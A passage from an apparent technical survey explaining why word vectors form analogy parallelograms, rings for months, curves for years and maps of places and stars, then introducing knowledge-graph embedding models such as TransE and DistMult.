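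Ethayarajh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.502 between squared distance and negative csPMI for random word pairs from Wikipedia, so csPMI accounts for about a quarter of the variation in squared distance. Across 14 relations from Google's set, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more between the pairs in a relation, with a correlation of −0.70. The variance was 0.35 for well-known capitals, with 95.4% accuracy, and 4.01 for currencies, with 9.2% accuracy.

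Frequency could explain much of this. A typical capital and its country co-occurred about 3,400 times, but a typical currency and its country only 19 times. Across the same 14 relations, accuracy correlates at 0.75 with the logarithm of the typical pair's count, slightly more strongly than with the variance of csPMI. Rare pairs have noisier csPMI values and less accurate vectors, so low accuracy would accompany high csPMI variance even if equal csPMI played no part in making analogies work.

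## Explanations from attributes that words share

Korchinski and colleagues offer an explanation for why the probability ratios for "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman" match. They propose that a word is a set of attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. The words in each pair differ only in gender, so both ratios reflect the same difference. The idea of a word as a set of attributes comes from psychology, where experimenters ask people to list the features of familiar things.

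The theory sets out to explain four facts about vectors made from the eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table:

- The strongest eigenvectors already separate words by meaning, in ways that correlate with analogies.
- Accuracy on analogies rises as the vectors include more eigenvectors, then levels off.
- Accuracy is higher if one takes the logarithm of the table first.
- Analogies survive when the text no longer contains the pairs concerned, such as "king" with "queen".

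The table here lists how many times more often each pair of words co-occurs than chance predicts. This "ratio table" is the PMI table before taking logarithms.

### Attributes that multiply

Each word has a value of +1 or −1 on each of *d* attributes, and every combination of values is a word, so there are 2^d words. Each attribute has a strength *s* between 0 and 1. If two words have the same value on an attribute, it multiplies their co-occurrence by 1 + *s*, and if they have different values, by 1 − *s*. Writing a_k and b_k for the values of words *i* and *j* on attribute *k*, the ratio table is

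$$M(i,j)=\prod_{k=1}^{d}\bigl(1+s_k\,a_k b_k\bigr)$$

This version assumes that both values of an attribute are equally common in text. In the general version, two words that share a rare value, such as royal, attract each other more than two words that both lack it.

Suppose that the only attributes are royal, with a strength of 0.5, and female, with a strength of 0.2. The four words then have these ratios:

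| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| queen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

"King" and "queen" match on royalty but not on gender, so their entry is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The probability ratios now match without any further assumption. With "woman" as the context word, the ratio of "king" to "queen" is 0.4/0.6 and the ratio of "man" to "woman" is 1.2/1.8, both about 0.67. Royalty contributes the same factor to the top and bottom of each fraction, so it cancels.

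### Why the logarithm gives exact parallelograms

A logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term for each attribute. Since a_k b_k can only be 1 or −1, each term takes only two values, and a constant plus a multiple of a_k b_k can reproduce both:

$$\log(1+s_k a_k b_k)=\tfrac12\log(1-s_k^2)+\beta_k\,a_k b_k,\qquad \beta_k=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

Adding up the attributes, and writing A for the sum of the constants, gives

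$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=A+\sum_{k=1}^{d}\beta_k\,a_k b_k$$

In the example, β is 0.55 for royal and 0.20 for female, and A is −0.16. For "man" and "king" the formula gives −0.16 − 0.55 + 0.20 = −0.51, which is the logarithm of 0.6.

A table with the entries a_k b_k contains a single pattern, the list of all the words' values on attribute k. The PMI table therefore consists of *d* attribute patterns and one constant pattern, so at most *d* + 1 of its eigenvectors have nonzero eigenvalues. With 8 attributes, there are 256 words and 256 eigenvectors, but at most 9 of those eigenvectors have nonzero eigenvalues.

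Each of these eigenvectors is a mixture of attribute patterns and the constant, so every number in a word's vector is a weighted sum of the word's attribute values, plus a constant, with the same weights for all words. The attributes of "queen" are those of "king" minus those of "man" plus those of "woman", so the same holds for the vectors, whatever the strengths.

(The paper describes the constant pattern as having the top eigenvalue. In this symmetric version A is always negative, so that eigenvalue is negative too. It doesn't matter for analogies, because the constant pattern gives every word the same number and drops out of every offset.)

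### Why the ratio table gets worse with more dimensions

Without the logarithm, multiplying out the two factors in the example leaves an extra term:

$$M(i,j)=1+s_1a_1b_1+s_2a_2b_2+s_1s_2\,(a_1a_2)(b_1b_2)$$

The last term adds a pattern for the product of a word's two attributes, which is positive for "man" and "queen" and negative for "woman" and "king". The eigenvalues of the four patterns are 4, 2, 0.8 and 0.4, and scaling each pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue gives these vectors:

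| Word | Constant | Royal | Female | Royal × female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.71 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1 | −0.71 | 0.45 | −0.32 |
| king | 1 | 0.71 | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| queen | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

With only the first two numbers, "king" and "queen" have the same vector, so no method could choose between them. Adding the third number separates them and makes the parallelogram exact. With the fourth, it is no longer exact, because "king" minus "man" plus "woman" has −0.95 in the last place, where "queen" has 0.32. The computed point is then closer to "king" (a distance of 1.10) than to "queen" (1.26).

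With *d* attributes, the ratio table has a pattern for every product of attributes, 2^d in all. A product breaks an analogy only if it includes both of the attributes that vary between the four words. Patterns enter the vectors in order of eigenvalue, and a product's eigenvalue is proportional to the product of its attributes' strengths. If all strengths are small and similar, the single attributes enter first, and every analogy works over a range of vector dimensions. If the strengths are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, however, the product of the first two (0.72) enters before the third attribute. Vectors with enough dimensions to represent the weak attribute therefore also contain this product, which interferes with analogies that vary both strong attributes.

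Simulations with 8 attributes behaved this way. When all the strengths were close to 0.5, vectors from the ratio table got every analogy right at 9, 37 and 93 dimensions, where they included every product of up to one, two or three attributes. But when the strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, vectors from the ratio table typically never got every analogy right, whereas those from the PMI table did from 8 dimensions upwards.

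### Accuracy and dimensions on Wikipedia

In the model, accuracy rises as the vectors gain dimensions because they can then represent more attributes. An analogy that depends on a weak attribute cannot be solved until the vectors have enough dimensions to include that attribute's eigenvector. In the simulations, the number of dimensions needed varied widely between attributes.

Korchinski and colleagues compared this with a Wikipedia table of 10,000 words, using Google's analogy questions. Accuracy emerged at low dimensions there too. The logarithm was always more accurate than the ratio table, and its accuracy levelled off at high dimensions. The model also accounts for the broad spread of the Wikipedia eigenvalues, because the separate bands for one, two and three attributes merge when the attributes vary in strength.

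But the advantage of the logarithm depends on a detail that the model leaves out. In the Wikipedia table, 0.01 was added to every ratio before taking logarithms, so a pair that never co-occurs gets −4.6 instead of minus infinity. Without such a limit, extreme values can ruin the result, as they did in the least-squares fit to PMI by Karkada and colleagues. The model doesn't have this problem as long as every strength is below 1, because every pair of words then co-occurs sometimes.

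I think the dependence on dimensions is the clearest difference from the rival theories, though it is hard to turn into a sharp test.

 

Arora and colleagues' hidden space has a fixed number of equally important dimensions, so it doesn't explain why one relation would appear before another. In the paraphrase theory, compression only adds error. The attribute model ties each relation to particular eigenvectors, but it can't predict where accuracy will level off because it has no independent way to count a language's attributes.

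### Noise and missing words

Real tables never follow the formula exactly. Suppose every PMI value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ, independently for each pair. In a table of *N* words, the largest eigenvalue of the noise is about 2σ√N, while that of an attribute is about βN. The attribute's eigenvalue grows faster because its effects are consistent across the table and add up, while the random errors mostly cancel. With 10,000 words and σ = 1, the largest eigenvalue of the noise is about 200, while that of even the weak "female" attribute in the example is about 2,000.

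In simulations with σ around 1, accuracy stayed excellent as long as the vectors had few dimensions. Vectors with more dimensions start to include eigenvectors of the noise, and analogies break down at roughly √N/σ dimensions, or about 16 for 256 words. This fits Levy and Goldberg's finding that uncompressed count vectors did much worse than word2vec when scored with the plain offset.

Assuming independent noise is optimistic, though. Korchinski and colleagues mention words with several senses, such as "bank", as a complication. The errors for "bank" would be similar across all words about rivers, and such shared errors can form strong eigenvectors of their own.

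It matters less that not every combination of attributes is a word. In one simulation, 12 attributes gave 4,096 possible words, and only a random 15% of them stayed in the vocabulary. That removed more than 97% of the table, and the remaining entries were noisy, yet accuracy was still excellent with 12 or more dimensions. The proof requires far more words than attributes, and the missing words must be a random selection. Real gaps aren't random; for example, "table" has no female counterpart. Such gaps blend several attributes into one eigenvector, but the parallelograms stay exact because the PMI formula holds for whichever words remain.

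### Deleting the pairs

The fourth fact comes from Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*. They used web text from a collection of 3 billion words to train the variant of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. For each of 26 relations, they then replaced every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal", with two sentences that each contained one of the words. This kept each word's frequency the same. They trained the model again on the altered text. In a stricter version, they replaced every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's whole list, so "Lisbon" no longer appeared with "Spain" either.

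| Relation | Original text | Pairs replaced | All combinations replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 91.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| Nationality adjectives | 86.4% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| World capitals | 49.4% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Cities and states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Opposites such as "before" and "after" | 27.6% | 27.6% | 35.1% |
| Average of 6 Google relations | 51.9% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| Average of 20 BATS relations | 18.3% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

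Most of the accuracy survives. Many of the new mistakes were also near misses: in the text without capital pairs, the question that should lead from "Spain" to "Madrid" gave "Barcelona" and "Valencia" first, with "Madrid" fifth. (It is not clear why the opposites improved. The harsher version replaced 42 million sentences for them, a large part of the text.)

The attribute model explains this. If each word has one partner, deleting the pairs changes one entry in each row of the PMI table. This shifts an eigenvalue by at most the largest deleted entry, which is tiny compared with eigenvalues in the thousands. "King" counts as male because of its co-occurrence with thousands of other words, and those counts remain. When Korchinski and colleagues erased the pairs' entries from their Wikipedia table, accuracy hardly fell. In simulations, it was still perfect at *d* dimensions, whether they erased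 the pairs for the strongest attribute or the weakest.

The losses in the table are too large for the word "hardly", particularly for capitals. One reason may be that Chiang and colleagues deleted whole sentences, which also removed the pair's co-occurrences with other words. Another may be that the argument only works for attributes that affect much of the vocabulary. Gender does, but "Paris" and "France" are linked by being French, an attribute that comparatively few words share. The second reason can't fully explain the losses, because nationality adjectives also depend on the country and lost very little.

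Deletion poses a problem for two of the rival theories. Ethayarajh and colleagues tie the distance between "king" and "queen" to how often the two words occur together, so removing their joint occurrences should move them far apart. However, their theory assumes vectors that fit every PMI value exactly, which short vectors don't. The second is the paraphrase theory of Allen and Hospedales. The harsher deletion removes every sentence with both "king" and "woman", so the set {"king", "woman"} induces no distribution in that text, yet 72.9% of the family analogies still worked. When a set is missing from ordinary text, Allen and Hospedales can reply that the sample is too small, but here the sentences were deleted deliberately.

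Arora and colleagues' theory also passes this test, because it estimates an offset from tens of thousands of context words, and losing a few of them makes little difference.

### Attributes that interact

The model's main assumption, independence, is stronger than necessary for the parallelogram. Suppose that royal words tend to appear near male words, perhaps because texts about royalty mention more men. This adds a term to the PMI formula that multiplies the royal value of one word by the gender value of the other. The eigenvectors then mix royalty with gender, but each word's PMI vector is still a weighted sum of its own attributes, so the parallelogram stays exact.

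Interactions between attributes within a single word distort the parallelogram. The other senses of "queen", such as the rock band, don't follow from being royal and female. If "queen" occurs near "guitar" three times as often as its two attributes predict, the parallelogram is off by log 3, or 1.1, in the entry for "guitar". Assuming that there are no such interactions is close to assuming that the probability ratios match, so the model explains the matching ratios less deeply than it first appears to. It does give a reason for them to match across a whole vocabulary at once, and it accounts for the eigenvectors.

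The model also assumes that sharing an attribute can only make words more likely to co-occur. Words with the same attributes therefore co-occur most, which makes "Hong" and "Kong" as much of a problem here as for the hidden-space theories. Adjective versus noun, one of the paper's examples of an attribute, fits badly too, because adjectives so often appear next to nouns. Letting *s* be negative would fix this. The attribute would then have a negative eigenvalue, which separate context vectors could represent while preserving the parallelograms.

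### Relations that don't change the same attributes

A relation forms parallelograms in this model only if it changes the same attributes in the same way for every pair, and many relations don't. The offsets from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Houston" to "Texas" can be equal only if "Dallas" and "Houston" have identical vectors. Going from "coffee" to "black" discards everything about coffee except its colour, and going from "cream" to "white" discards different things. On the original text, Chiang and colleagues found accuracies of 14.1% for cities and states, 11.2% for things and their colours, and 9.6% for animals and their categories. Animals and their young scored only 3.6%, although that relation seems to change only one attribute, so many-to-one relations are not the only cause of low accuracy. Rare words such as "larva" may be part of the reason.

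Perfect synonyms share all their attributes, so their offset should be zero and the analogy test can only return a near neighbour of the third word. More generally, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that whether linear structure appears depends on the model, the test set and the linguistic feature. The attribute model could explain why it depends on the linguistic feature.

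Some attributes apply to only part of the vocabulary. "Table" is neither male nor female, for example, so Korchinski and colleagues also analyse attributes with a third, neutral value. Each attribute then has a second, weaker pattern that separates neutral words from the rest. The PMI vector is still a sum with one part for each attribute, so the parallelograms remain.

The same kind of sum appears in networks that process sequences. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) treats a vector as a sum of parts, each combining a role, such as a position in a sequence, with a filler, such as the digit in that position. In trained networks, the vector for the sequence 2 1 7, minus that for 3 1 0, plus that for 3 5 0, should then be close to the vector for 2 5 7. Analogies of this type were correct 99.2% of the time. Roles and fillers correspond closely to attributes and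 their values, but this account starts from the structure of the vectors rather than from word counts.

Nested categories are harder to describe with a list of attributes, because the difference between birds and fish applies only to animals. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, replace the list with a tree taken from WordNet. They assume that co-occurrence depends only on the number of steps between two words in the tree. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted curve gives an M* (the bounded stand-in for PMI) of 0.57 for words one step apart, such as "tree" and "plant", and 0.17 for words two steps apart, such as "tree" and "organism".

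They prove that the first eigenvector depends only on a word's depth in the tree, and that the next leading eigenvectors split the tree from coarse to fine. The second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Vectors computed from Wikipedia-style co-occurrence tables showed this order across many small trees, although the tests excluded candidate words with more than one sense. In this geometry, the offsets from "animal" to "bird" and from "plant" to "tree" share little except the change in depth, which may be why analogies about categories do so badly.

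Graded attributes, such as temperature or the time of year, require another extension of the model. Two word pairs that differ in a graded attribute still form a parallelogram if both start at the same value and both end at the same value. But the step from "cool" to "warm" may differ from the step from "warm" to "hot" unless the attribute's effect on PMI is linear. Karkada and colleagues combined yes/no attributes with a season for each word, again letting their effects multiply. Taking logarithms puts the season and the attributes in separate eigenvectors, so words can form parallelograms along some directions and a curve along others.

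## Why months form circles and years form lines

No single offset can represent "next month". If adding the same vector always led from one month to the next, adding it twelve times to "January" would lead back to "January". The offset would have to be zero, so all twelve months would have the same vector.

Language models arrange the months in a ring instead. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports rings of months and weekdays in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A hidden state is the vector that a language model computes for a token in a particular text. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) shows that a linear formula can recover the positions of places and the dates of events from hidden states.

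Karkada and colleagues trace both findings to one regularity in text. Relative to chance, January and February co-occur about as often as November and December, because co-occurrence depends mainly on the time between two months. They call this translation symmetry, since shifting both months by the same amount has little effect on how often they co-occur.

### Twelve months

Number the months from 0 to 11, and suppose that the entry for months *i* and *j* in M* (the bounded stand-in for PMI) is C(*j* − *i*), which depends only on the gap. A gap of *d* months forwards counts the same as *d* months backwards. Now take a wave that completes *k* cycles in a year, cos(2π*km*/12), and multiply the table by it. The result for month *i* is

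$$\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+d)}{12}=\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12}\;\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}$$

Expanding the cosine on the left also produces terms with sin(2π*kd*/12), but these cancel because forward and backward gaps have the same C. Applying the table therefore only rescales the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector, and the sum on the right is its eigenvalue λ_k. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue.

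A word's vector contains each eigenvector scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. For *k* from 1 to 5, each cosine and sine pair therefore gives month *m* the position

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{6}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12},\;\sin\frac{2\pi km}{12}\right)$$

The 6 appears because the squares of a wave's twelve entries add up to 6. With *k* = 1, the months lie on a circle in calendar order, 30 degrees apart.

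As an invented example, let C be 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 for gaps of zero to six months.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Radius of circle | Angle from one month to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.61 | 30° |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 60° |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 90° |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 120° |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 150° |

C falls smoothly as the gap between months grows, so the slowest wave is the strongest and the two leading dimensions show a circle. A third dimension adds a wave with two cycles per year, which lifts two opposite sides of the circle and lowers the other two, forming a saddle.

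If we consider only the circle, the offset from "January" to "February" points in nearly the same direction as the one from "February" to "March" (a cosine of 0.87) and is the exact opposite of the one from "July" to "August". With all the waves included, even successive offsets have a cosine of −0.19, so the vector-offset test would show little similarity between them.

Karkada and colleagues found that the real counts for months fit this picture well, with C falling roughly exponentially except at C(0), which measures how often a month occurs near itself. This exception matters little, because changing C(0) shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount and so keeps their order the same. If C(0) in the example were 0 instead of 1, the slowest wave would still be the strongest, at 1.20. Words that seldom occur near themselves are therefore less of a problem here than they were for the theories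 of a hidden space.

The vectors represented the 25,000 most common words in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The months formed a loop in the right order, except that "May" was out of place because it is usually a verb. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, all 365 dates traced the predicted curves. The formulas usually gave the wrong overall size for the loops because they leave out negative eigenvalues, but they gave the right relative sizes for the waves.

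Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, had a similar ring. When the model received only the names of the months, its vector for "May" stayed off the ring in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the vector moved closer to the ring from layer to layer, because the model could use the context to distinguish the month from the verb "may".

### Years and places

A sequence of years has two ends, so its waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with the gap, the first pattern mostly rises from the earliest year to the latest. The second separates the middle years from both ends, and later patterns oscillate faster. The size of pattern *n* is

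$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

where k_n is its frequency and σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls. Faster waves are smaller, so the first two dimensions show a smooth open curve and further dimensions add ripples.

The counts place the years in order along a curve rather than a straight line. The squared distance between two years *d* apart is 2C(0) − 2C(*d*), which levels off once *d* is large enough that C(*d*) is close to zero. If the years were equally spaced on a straight line, the distance would keep growing. The curve therefore has to keep bending into new dimensions.

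Word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curve, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that their years break the symmetry. The curve also appeared in Gemma, along with an unrelated pattern in which years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar vectors because the model tokenizes each digit separately.

Places need two coordinates. Karkada and colleagues built a table for the 48 contiguous US states in which co-occurrence depended only on the distance between the states' centres. The states are unevenly spaced, so the table's eigenvectors have no neat formula, but a computer can still find them. The strongest ones varied slowly across the map, for instance from one coast to the other. Similar patterns appeared in word vectors, in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, Karkada and colleagues first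 had to set aside the strongest pattern, which picked out states with two-token names, such as "New York". They compared the patterns by eye and chose the table's two parameters the same way, so this is weaker evidence than the curves for months and years.

### Reading off a date or a position

Gurnee and Tegmark ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through the Llama 2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each name or headline, then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to predict a date or a latitude and longitude. The probes worked for the whole world, for the United States and within New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

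It may seem odd that a weighted sum can recover a position from a curve made of waves. The reason is that waves can add up to a straight line. For a position *x* between −1 and 1,

$$x=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin\pi x-\tfrac12\sin2\pi x+\tfrac13\sin3\pi x-\dots\right)$$

The first wave accounts for 61% of the variation in *x*, the first three for 83% and the first ten for 94%. The share rises slowly because waves on a loop have the same value at both ends, whereas *x* jumps from 1 to −1 where the ends meet. The waves for an open sequence don't have to match at the ends, so the first one accounts for more of the variation.

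Karkada and colleagues prove that on a loop, the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/*r*, where *r* is the number of patterns the probe can use. With two coordinates, the guarantee weakens to 1/√*r*. They tested this on word vectors for the years since 1900, fitting probes to 60 years at a time. The error on those 60 years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years jumped when the number of patterns reached 60, a common sign of overfitting. A penalty on large weights removed the jump.

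The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion, arguing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". The word-vector results support part of this objection. A probe can read years from vectors that contain only pair counts, so a successful probe is not evidence of anything richer. Language models may still have something richer, but finding it would take a different test.

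### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

The ring does not depend on how often months co-occur with each other. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the entry for each pair of months in the Wikipedia table to its chance value and leaving every other count alone. Their abstract instead describes removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, a more drastic change that would also have removed some of the months' co-occurrences with other words.

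Vectors of 1,000 numbers computed from the altered table still placed the months in a ring in the right order ("May" was again left out). The dot products between months also came close to the erased values. As in the deletion test on analogies, co-occurrences with other words make up for the loss. For example, "December" still co-occurs more with "ski" than "August" does, and less with "beach".

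To show how such words rebuild the ring, Karkada and colleagues suppose that each seasonal word *i* has a favourite time of year, t_i. Its probability at time *t* is

$$p(i\mid t)=p(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr)$$

where *g* is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is known, averaging over the year gives

$$p(i,j)=p(i)\,p(j)\,\bigl(1+K(t_i-t_j)\bigr)$$

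Here K is the average of the product of the two words' *g* values. K depends only on the gap between the two words' peak times, so the symmetry that the first derivation assumed follows from a shared cause. As with yes/no attributes, the eigenvalues grow with the number of words involved, so erasing the 144 entries for pairs of months makes little difference when enough words are seasonal.

A table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words gave the right order of the months, even with the months' co-occurrences with one another erased. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not, as they have no season. With more seasonal words, the error fell in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. For the larger tests, Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words by comparing their vectors with those of the months, so the results show that the vocabulary contains the information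 but not how widely it is spread.

### From calendars to chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. A symmetry group is a collection of rearrangements that leave something unchanged, such as the twelve ways of shifting the calendar. Shifting it by one month turns a cosine wave into a mixture of the cosine and sine waves of the same frequency. In general, the possible patterns divide into small families, called irreducible representations, and the group's rearrangements mix patterns only within a family. If the co-occurrence table has the symmetry, its eigenvectors come from these families. The symmetry determines which shapes are available, and the strength of each shape depends on the text.

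For the months, Storan and colleagues used the Wikipedia sample text8. They kept only the 16% of occurrences of "may" that looked like the month, for example because a number came before it. After rotating the predictions to line up with the vectors, they found an average cosine of 0.96 between the two, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months. Without the filter for "may", the average was 0.90. These figures mostly measure how symmetric the counts are, because the vectors and the predictions came from the same table. The symmetry isn't perfect, since the two eigenvalues for the slowest wave should be equal but were 2.17 and 1.59.

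The 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music, have a richer symmetry that combines transposition and inversion. Transposition moves every note by the same interval, and inversion turns the intervals upside down, which exchanges major and minor. Storan and colleagues counted how often pairs of chords occurred near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. A table with the full symmetry has 19 free numbers instead of 300, yet it accounted for 82% of the variation in the counts.

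The theory predicts two circles of equal size in the same plane, one for major chords and one for minor. In the strongest plane, raising a chord by a semitone rotates it by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart sit next to each other, forming the circle of fifths that musicians have long used to organise keys. The predictions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the Bach vectors. The figure was 0.91 in ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, in a layer that Storan and colleagues chose because the pattern was strong there. With the chords shuffled, the figures were 0.40 for the Bach vectors and 0.29 for ChordBERT. When the symmetry was assumed, 12 chorales predicted the remaining music about as well as 50 did without it.

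The third case corrects a 2026 report by Berdnikov and Liokumovich that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the night sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the patterns should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The three slowest are the coordinates of a point on a sphere. Five faster ones should follow, then seven faster still, so the plain sphere is only the strongest part of a more complicated surface.

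Storan and colleagues found these faster patterns in the hidden states that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the average cosine with the predictions was 0.92 for the three slowest patterns and 0.73 for the next five, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects. Five of the seven models had the expected order of patterns. One of the other two, GPT-OSS-120B, had little spherical structure.

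The evidence from text is weaker. Word vectors made from four old stargazing guides had a cosine of only 0.55 with the three slowest patterns, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. In simulations, a perfectly symmetric text of the same length usually scored no higher, and one 32 to 64 times as long would have matched Mistral. But Storan and colleagues picked the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their counts correlated with the cosine of the angle between objects. That cosine is the dot product of two points on the plain sphere, so the selection favoured the result. The much larger text8 had no such correlation, partly because many star names, such as "Peacock", have other meanings. The guides show that some texts contain a map of the sky, but not that the models learned their own maps this way.

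Storan and colleagues also accept that most families of words have no such symmetry, and that their theorems cover word vectors, not hidden states.

### Whether models calculate with the ring

The symmetry of pair counts explains why a ring forms, but a model might never use the ring. Engels and colleagues tested models on 144 questions such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125. GPT-2 answered only 10, although it also has a ring of months.

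In the two better models, the ring affects the answer. Engels and colleagues moved the starting month or weekday to another position on its ring and replaced the rest of its hidden state with an average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the answer for the new starting point almost as strongly as replacing the whole hidden state did.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating the ring. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction produced either the expected sum or a number exactly 100 too high in over 60% of cases. The model often computed the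 right sum even when it named the wrong month.

The timing also counts against rotation. The model combines the two inputs in layer 18, but a ring for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25. The addition does involve circles, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, because the ring could supply the starting month to a calculation that uses ordinary numbers.

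It is also unclear whether the space between two points on a ring means anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's vector towards Sunday in Mistral 7B, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the ring represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

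They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's vector halfway to the next day along the ring. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same length outside the plane of the ring, in a direction that separated "late" from "early", changed it by one to two hours. When the prompt was uncertain between two days, as in "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vectors stayed near the direction of one day or the other and moved towards the centre, so they didn't fill the gaps between days.

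When Gupta and colleagues moved a weekday's vector steadily around the ring in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the ring is better described as seven separate states. The symmetry argument is consistent with this, because it determines only where the words go. English has no words for points between Monday and Tuesday, whereas the 365 dates fill in the loop of the year.

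## Relations between entities in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Edinburgh, capital of, Scotland). The subjects and objects, which can be words, people, places or other things, are its entities. The graph states explicitly how Edinburgh is related to Scotland, whereas a program working from text has to infer the relation from the surrounding words.

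Knowledge graphs have large gaps. In Freebase, for example, 71% of people have no recorded place of birth (Balažević, 2021, *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations*). Researchers therefore train models to predict missing facts from known ones, a task called link prediction. Most of these models learn a vector for each entity and a transformation for each relation. The transformation should bring the subject's vector close to the object's.

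Training is similar to word2vec's. For each known fact, the program creates false ones by replacing the subject or object with a random entity, then adjusts the numbers so that the known fact scores higher. To test a model, researchers hide one entity of a fact and rank all the entities as candidates. The usual measure, Hits@10, is how often the right entity ranks in the top ten. This measure counts a true answer as a mistake if it is missing from the graph.

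### Adding, multiplying or both

Models differ mainly in what a relation does to the subject's vector **s** before the comparison with the object's vector **o**.

| Model | Score of a fact | The relation's part |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖**s** + **r** − **o**‖² | an offset **r** |
| DistMult | **s**ᵀ**Ro** | a table **R** that only rescales each number |
| TuckER | **s**ᵀ**Ro** | a table **R** mixed from tables that all relations share |
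| MuRE | −‖**Rs** + **r** − **o**‖² + b_s + b_o | a rescaling **R** and an offset **r** |

The offset in TransE comes from the parallelograms of word vectors and has the same trouble with many-to-one relations, such as the one between cities and their state. Multiplication avoids this by removing the differences between the cities. If "Dallas" is at (1, 2) and "Houston" is at (1, −2), multiplying the second coordinate by zero moves both to (1, 0), and an offset can then move them to "Texas".

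*Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) compared TransE with DistMult on 401 relations from Freebase. For relations that link one subject to many objects, TransE ranked the right object in the top ten 17.4% of the time and DistMult 46.7%. For one-to-one relations, the scores were closer, at 68.7% and 73.7%.

*Analogical Inference for Multi-Relational Embeddings* (2017) points out a different weakness in DistMult, which always gives a fact and its reverse the same score. For example, it scores "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland" and "Scotland is the capital of Edinburgh" equally.

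Combining a full table with an additive part does not always improve a model. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a model with both scored 49.4% overall, below TransE (54.7%) and DistMult (58.5%), probably because it had too many numbers to fit. Small gaps between models also mean little, because training settings affect scores so much. Yang and colleagues got 53.9% from TransE on a larger set of Freebase relations, while its makers had reported 47.1% on the same set, and *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) describes similar gains for DistMult.

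### Three classes of relation

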